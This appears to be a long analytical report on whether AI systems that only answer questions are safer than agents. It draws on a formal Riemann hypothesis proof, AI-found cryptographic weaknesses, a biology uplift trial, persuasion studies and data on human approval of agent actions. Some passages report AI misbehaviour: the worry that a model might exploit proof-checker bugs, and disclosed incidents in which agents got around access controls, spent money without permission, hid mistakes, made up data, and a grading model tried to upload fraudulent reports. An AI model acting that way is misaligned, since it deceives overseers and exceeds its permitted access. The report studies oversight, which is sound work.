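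The proof adapts an older argument for a related theorem. That argument relies on functions that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and using a chain of length √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*.

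An earlier attempt on the same problem better shows how such a system runs. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the proportion of zeros that lie on the line. It worked in a scaffold with access to a command line and the internet. All 650 ideas from its first session failed. In the second, one copy of Claude coordinated about 60 others, ran 2,400 commands and downloaded 54 research papers. Anthropic's annotated record shows that some copies refereed others' work, though it leaves out the model's private reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings.

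### What the independent checks covered

A paper on a problem this hard would normally take experts months or years to review, as TechSpot notes in *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The Lean proof took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking four things:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote it, so nobody had tailored it to this proof.
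- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found that they matched exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations the proof used.

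In 2026, AI models became very good at finding software bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an AI try this unless asked, but the worry led him to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

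The guarantee for con-leche still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the software used to build and run the checker works correctly. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) explains that Breitner therefore had an AI translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions, and both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

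Opening the answer also carried a risk, because a Lean proof arrives as source code, and compiling it can run commands on the reader's computer. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that when he tested an AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated it from the rest of his machine because such code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the independent checkers worked on an export that contained only the proof and could not run any commands. Without such precautions, even a system allowed to output only proofs could affect far more than people's beliefs.

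### What a proof checker leaves open

A checker can't tell whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard's example is an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as properly written, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Nobody could prove this statement, but a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

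Such mistakes are harder to spot when a statement depends on many definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because Mathlib already had the definitions. By contrast, the AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of certain algebraic structures, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

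Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper. Of the roughly 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard found that about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying another OpenAI result did not match the written argument. A reader could therefore trust the formal theorem and still be misled by the written explanation.

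A proof can also be correct without being understandable. According to Maier, two days after the announcement, nobody could explain Alpöge's proof from beginning to end, not even Alpöge. Anthropic staff and Claude soon wrote a much shorter version, which has about 76,000 lines in its compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine, while an ordinary computer could compile the compact version in one or two hours. Rubinstein is using AI to write a guide for human readers, but his 265-page draft still lacks full proofs for thirteen steps.

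### Which useful questions have checkable answers

This works for software as well as mathematics. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into the Lean programming language and proved the result correct for every possible input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using AI to produce machine-checked proofs about cryptographic code already in use.

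These proofs show only that a program meets its specification, the formal description of what it should do. A natural specification for a compression program is that unpacking a packed file gives back the original. But a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this specification and saves no space. Somebody has to notice that the specification should also mention size.

The table shows how the difficulty increases for other kinds of question.

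| Question | How people can check the answer | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| What are the factors of this number? | multiply them | the arithmetic |
| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | run a proof checker | the checker and the formal statement |
| Does this program do what it should? | check a proof about the code | the specification, compiler and hardware |
| Will this bridge design carry the load? | simulate it and test parts of it | the physical model and the choice of tests |
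| How likely is this bank to fail? | compare many past forecasts with results | that the next forecast is like the earlier ones |
| Which treatment is best for this patient? | run trials on similar patients | that the patient is similar enough |
| Should the government rescue the bank? | no agreed test | forecasts and judgments about what matters |

A forecast is hard to check even after the event. If a bank fails after an oracle gave it a 10% chance of failing, the forecast may still have been right. People can test the oracle's calibration over many past forecasts, but this doesn't verify its next one. A deceptive system could forecast honestly for years and then lie once. A proof checker doesn't have this problem because it examines each new proof in full.

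Some medical answers are easy to check. For example, a vitamin C test confirmed MAI-DxO's diagnosis of scurvy. But showing that one treatment works better than another usually takes a trial, and people may be harmed before it ends. Answers to policy questions are even harder to check, since people disagree about what would count as a good result.

Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore still largely right. Verified software could make banks and hospitals harder to attack, which is more useful in practice than a theorem about whole numbers. But people would also want an advanced AI's advice on what to build, which treatments to try and how to govern other AI systems, and no simple program can check most of that advice. A correct answer, such as a proven method of breaking a common cipher, can also be harmful.

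### Correct answers from agents

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it find a proof. Williams (2026) recalls this story in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The real proof needed nothing like this, as Ngo had expected. But this doesn't show that a system can do the task without being an agent, because Claude is a general-purpose model that can plan and use tools, unlike the specialised prover Yudkowsky imagined in 2021.

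A proof checker could not distinguish these cases, because every kernel would have accepted the same 17 million lines if the agent in Bostrom's story had written them.

Easy checking may help developers build stronger agents. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program that recognises correct answers can provide one millions of times without a human judge. Yudkowsky said the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming. In either case, systems trained this way may be most capable in the subjects where their answers are easiest to check.

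People who rely on checked answers still need to control what the system can do while it works. In August, Claude's agents could run commands and download files as they searched for a proof. Checking the finished proof doesn't show what else a system did with that access.

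## What answers alone have been shown to change

There is now some evidence about what happens when an AI supplies only words and people do all the acting. It comes from cryptography, a biology laboratory and experiments on political persuasion. The effects range from almost nothing to a change of plans across much of the technology industry. The reasons they vary so much matter more to the case for oracles than any single result.

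### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects data on the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

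The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing recent discoveries by AI companies as one reason. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to adopt the new methods "as soon as possible". British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

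People wrote the warnings and rescheduled the work, and no model needed to access anyone's encrypted data. The public advice left out the findings and gave only a few bits of information, which even a low-bandwidth oracle could provide: some current methods have weaknesses that the new standards do not share.

The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks. Taking away a model's tools would not protect a finding like this, because anyone who obtained a copy of the finding could use it without the model. In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two attacks that researchers discovered using its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses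 with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

The case is limited as evidence about oracles because the companies have not described their methods, and the models may have run programs and experiments, as Claude did when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. We can infer that an answer matters a great deal once it exists, but not that a system confined to answering questions could have found it. Using the findings may also take a lot of computing power. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing.

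An answer like this can also affect messages that people sent years ago. In its advisory, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Moving to new encryption methods protects future messages but not copies already collected.

### Should the research slow down?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't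 slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. It defended testing models for these abilities before release, on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

Shafi Goldwasser, who received the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people can trust a method only after many others have tried to break it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

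The discoveries support her second point. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could probably do so too. But she doesn't fully address the fear of theft, which is a reason to pause. Research that nobody has done can't be stolen, and a delay of even a year would give banks and hospitals more time to change their systems. The disagreement depends largely on how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses, which is very hard to estimate from outside.

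### Novices in a biology laboratory

People can use a mathematical finding as soon as they understand it, but many dangerous activities also take practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can supply that skill. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

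The participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work, so they had to find methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

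Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people succeeded in either group. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73%.

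Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and users.

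The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were much worse at DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words. People who used the chatbots more did not do better at growing cells.

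These results are better evidence of how difficult the work is than of what AI can do now. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and every model in the trial is now more than a year old. Wrong DNA sequences come from a lack of knowledge, so better models may avoid them, and Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems built for biology already make fewer such errors. Poor manual skill is a different problem, although a model that can judge photographs of somebody's cells might help with that too. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

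The conditions were also easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some dangerous requests, so public versions might have helped less. Participants received a laboratory, materials and hourly pay, which a person working alone would not have. But they could not study at home, and a determined person could take much longer than eight weeks or use tools that automate laboratory work.

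### Changing minds in conversation

Sycophantic answers push people further towards what they already think. Persuasion experiments test whether a chatbot can move them the other way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a certain position, and then rated the statement again.

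The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, though the message still moved people by about seven points.

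Facts, or claims that looked like facts, persuaded people most effectively. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The averages across all combinations were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

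But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it produced more false claims without persuading people any better. More likely, a model runs out of good evidence when it packs in as many claims as possible.

The study also measured how much more persuasive a system becomes when it chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which was Yudkowsky's worry about the `report` step. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With open-weight models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points of persuasion. Most of the persuasive effect occurred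 without this search, but every model already had instructions to persuade. The experiments therefore don't measure how far people's opinions move when they ask an oracle a neutral question and it tries to answer honestly.

### Better than debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

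The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to a similar length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This is some evidence for Armstrong and O'Rorke's idea that restricting an oracle's output makes it less able to influence people. But the restricted AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so a limit of fifty words per message is far too loose to prevent persuasion.

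In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. All the conversations were in writing, so the experiment did not test how AI compares with a canvasser at someone's door.

People can also change their minds without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

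The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. An oracle may therefore influence action partly by prompting people to do what they already favour, which a study that measures only opinions would miss. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

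### When people talk about something else

All these experiments began by getting someone to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the topic has to come up naturally. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had already used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

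| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from chance. Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

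Conversations with no mention of the subject can't explain the whole difference. If the people in them were unaffected, the average effect on the others was about 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also brief, since the chatbot could raise the subject only in passing and at most once in a conversation.

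A slanted chatbot can have a noticeable effect once someone asks about the subject it slants. In a separate test in the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced or a favourable account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

This is the best evidence that an AI's power to persuade may remain small in ordinary use. It also supports the intended restriction that an oracle speak only when asked, since such a system has few chances to raise a subject itself. However, the result covers only one policy, which few people think about much. If people consulted an oracle about how to vote, it could try to persuade them without having to raise the subject.

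### What determines the size of the effect

The results are easier to compare if we separate learning what to do from doing it. Suppose a beginner doing a project has a 50% chance of finding the right method online and, after finding it, a 10% chance of carrying it out, so the overall chance of success is 5%. An oracle that always supplies the right method can raise this only to 10%, because the practical work remains an obstacle.

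If the method is so obscure that the beginner has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it, the same oracle raises the chance of success from one in 100,000 to 10%. If a computer can also do the practical work, success may become almost certain. The biology trial resembles the first case, because the internet group could look up much of the same information and both groups still had to handle cells. The cryptographic findings are closer to the last case, since the main remaining obstacle is computing power.

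| | Cryptographic weakness | Laboratory method | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people find it without the AI? | not in public | mostly | mostly |
| What is left for people to do? | write software and pay for computing | weeks of skilled work | vote, sign or donate |
| How many readers does a large effect take? | possibly one | a few who succeed | many |
| How can readers check it? | run the attack, or ask experts | see whether the experiment works | look up each claim |

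The number of people who ask matters most when answers change beliefs. An open conversation raised support for basic income by 21 points among those who had it. If one user in 20 had such a conversation, average support among all users would rise by about one point. The total effect would be much larger if most voters asked an AI about the issue before an election. When many people act on the same answer, they may also change the thing it describes, as when a forecast starts a bank run.

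Checking can either reduce or increase an answer's effect. People who looked up a chatbot's claims would find many of the false ones, but few will check 22 claims during a nine-minute chat. Checking also helps someone who wants to misuse an answer, because they no longer need to trust the AI. A post about Anthropic's July findings, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack on a cipher is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler improvements are harder to verify and often need human experts. The answers that are easiest to check are otherwise the safest to accept from an oracle, but they can also be the easiest to misuse.

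One reason to doubt that answers alone can do much harm is that people, materials and institutions still stand in the way. The evidence supports this argument for persuasion that has to wait for an opportunity and for laboratory work, where even forecasters with relevant expertise had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the main tasks. The argument is weaker when someone has already started the conversation and needs only a minute to sign a petition or make a donation.

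Institutions have so far responded well in the cryptography case. The government and large companies began replacing vulnerable methods before anyone had published an attack. But they could do so only because the companies that found the weaknesses reported them. An attacker who got the same answer would have had good reason to keep it secret.

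## Why tools are turned into agents, and whether rules could prevent it

In the experiments on persuasion and laboratory work, the AI's words could have no further effect unless a person acted on them. Keeping a person in that role takes time and money. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents can be more intelligent than tools, but it also makes an economic argument that would hold even if the two were equally intelligent.

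People rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver wants directions in order to reach the airport. An investor wants a tip in order to profit from a trade, and a tip that is valid for only a few microseconds is useless to anyone who has to read it first. A tool leaves the last part of the job to its user, so Gwern expects customers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the shift from tools to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

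### Approval as the slow step

The pressure grows as AI gets faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If that part used to take a fraction *p* of the total time and now runs *s* times faster, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 minutes to process. A clerk spends 90 of them gathering documents and working out the payment, and a manager spends 10 reading the result and approving it. If an AI does the clerk's part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 minutes and the claim takes 10.9, about 9 times faster than before. If the company also drops the approval, the claim takes 0.9 minutes, about 111 times faster than the original 100.

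| Speed of the clerk's part | Minutes with approval | Minutes without approval | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| as before | 100 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 9 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 10.09 | 0.09 | 112 times |

The manager's speed doesn't change, but the approval step, which was hardly worth removing at first, ends up taking nearly all the time. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions. Trading firms therefore keep people out of the loop, and may be unable to step in quickly when something goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

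The formula gives the time one claim takes, but an insurer may care more about how many claims its staff can handle. In an eight-hour day, one person doing all the work could finish about five claims, while a manager who only approves them could handle 48. A company might be content with ten times the output, as long as its competitors also kept the approval step.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had already become the bottleneck for the company's agents. By August 2026, agents that employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents waiting for a person caused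 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. Few other workplaces are likely to use agents this heavily yet.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if reviewers catch mistakes. Gwern argues that people get worse at this as the systems improve, and gives the example of advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human member, sometimes through a mere slip of the mouse. Someone who nearly always follows a program also gets little practice in judging it.

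There is now direct evidence that users approve requests out of habit. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked for permission before it ran a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so nearly all of these approvals could have been correct. To find out, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

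Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that the automated check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate to just 89.6%.

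The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, which suggests that people dislike being asked.

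Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for individual and team users of Claude Code, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. The check sits where the Guardrail does in LawZero's design, although its developers trained it differently. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, agrees that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

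Users were much more critical when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of the rejected plans may have been unsuitable rather than dangerous, but users seem to have read them. This is encouraging for Karnofsky's version of a tool, in which the user makes one decision about a plan and its alternatives instead of many decisions about single commands.

### How much work people delegate

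If Gwern is right, delegated work should make up a growing share of AI use. The figures so far are mixed. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its programming interface, which connects Claude to companies' own software, followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on its chat site. In January 2026, it reported that augmentation, in which users learn, get feedback or work through a task with Claude, had grown to just over half of conversations on the chat site. PPC Land reports that this figure was 53% by February and that automation through the programming interface had fallen sharply, though partly because of how the analysis classified workflows. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly on both the chat site and the programming interface.

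These categories are only a rough guide to whether people are turning tools into agents. Someone who asks for a finished essay and accepts the first draft has delegated the writing, but the system has only produced text. Someone else may work closely with an agent while it changes files on their computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined actions instead, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

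The same study found that people give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. This can work well for a programmer, who can usually undo a bad edit, but it doesn't help once an email has been sent.

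### Prescribing in Utah

Utah is letting medical AI move from advice to action in stages. The state can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, as the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In December 2025 it began a pilot in which an AI from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI could only renew prescriptions that a human doctor had first issued, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Physicians would review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

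The state's Medical Board worried that the system would authorise refills independently. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointing to the pilot's safeguards and promising to involve the board more in future. Over the first five months, while doctors were still checking each case, they agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the figures came from the physicians themselves.

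In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI issue first prescriptions. The app, from a company called Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to adults, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
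3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of the prescriptions once a week.

In any of these stages, the app could make the same recommendation for a patient. Moving from the first stage to the second is Karnofsky's switch from `report` to `execute`, and in the third stage people check less.

Throughout, the app can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. This makes it much like a low-bandwidth oracle whose answers go to a pharmacy. Its safety depends mainly on which treatments are on the list, and a physician who spots a poor choice the next day can usually still tell the patient to stop.

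The first stage is too small to show that the app can safely work alone. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but that rate is a poor measure of rare, serious mistakes. If the app made one such mistake per 500 patients, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none among the first 100. There would be a 63% chance of at least one among the next 500, but by then the physician would find it only after the app had issued the prescription.

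The economic argument applies here too. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so the company probably can't afford to have a physician read every case indefinitely.

### Harms that require more than answers

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI models by mid-October 2026. OpenAI had set up a public page for them after a July hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the incidents dated from May or June. In some of the more serious cases, agents got around access controls, spent money without permission or changed systems they were not supposed to touch.

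A system that could only answer questions could not have done these things directly. It might have explained how to do them, but a person would then have had to decide to act. Other cases did not depend on the power to act. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes six cases that OpenAI published in September, in which models hid mistakes and made up data, both of which an oracle could do in its answers.

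We can't estimate how often agents misbehave from nineteen cases, but the cases do show a weakness of reviewing actions afterwards. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it published in October only months after they happened. Utah's pilot avoids this delay in its second stage by requiring a physician to check every day. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. An automated check that replaces human approval could misbehave in the same way. Part of OpenAI's response was to limit what models could do, by blocking them from the live internet during training and evaluation.

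### Proposals for keeping AI a tool

If every insurer had to keep its manager's ten minutes, none would lose business by doing so. A rule could therefore remove much of the economic pressure, if it covered all the competitors and somebody could check that they followed it. Such a rule requires a workable line between tools and agents.

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) argues that AI should remain an instrument of human purposes, and that being an agent takes forethought, intention and self-reflection, which current machines lack. By this definition, a program that books taxis is a tool no matter how much it does without asking, so the definition can't help a regulator decide which programs need a person's approval.

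In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a more detailed alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. A large collection of specialised services could together do any task at a superhuman level, including developing new services, without any single agent pursuing broad, long-term goals. For a city's transport, one service might forecast demand, another draft timetables and a third look for safety problems, while people chose among the results. Drexler would give each service a limited job, with limited time and resources. Developers could check these limits by controlling what each service learns from, receives and produces, even if they didn't understand its internal workings.

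Gwern's argument applies to the connections between such services. If people carry each result from one service to the next, they become the slow step, and a company can save time by letting a program do it. Drexler accepted that people could assemble general agents out of services, but expected the other services to help keep those agents in check. He also thought the industry would naturally specialise, but so far developers have mostly trained general models such as Claude. Some of his structure survives in how people use these models, as in MAI-DxO's five roles.

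Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed stricter rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he would ban building them for now. Systems with one or two of these properties would still be allowed as tools. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous and capable but has a narrow job.

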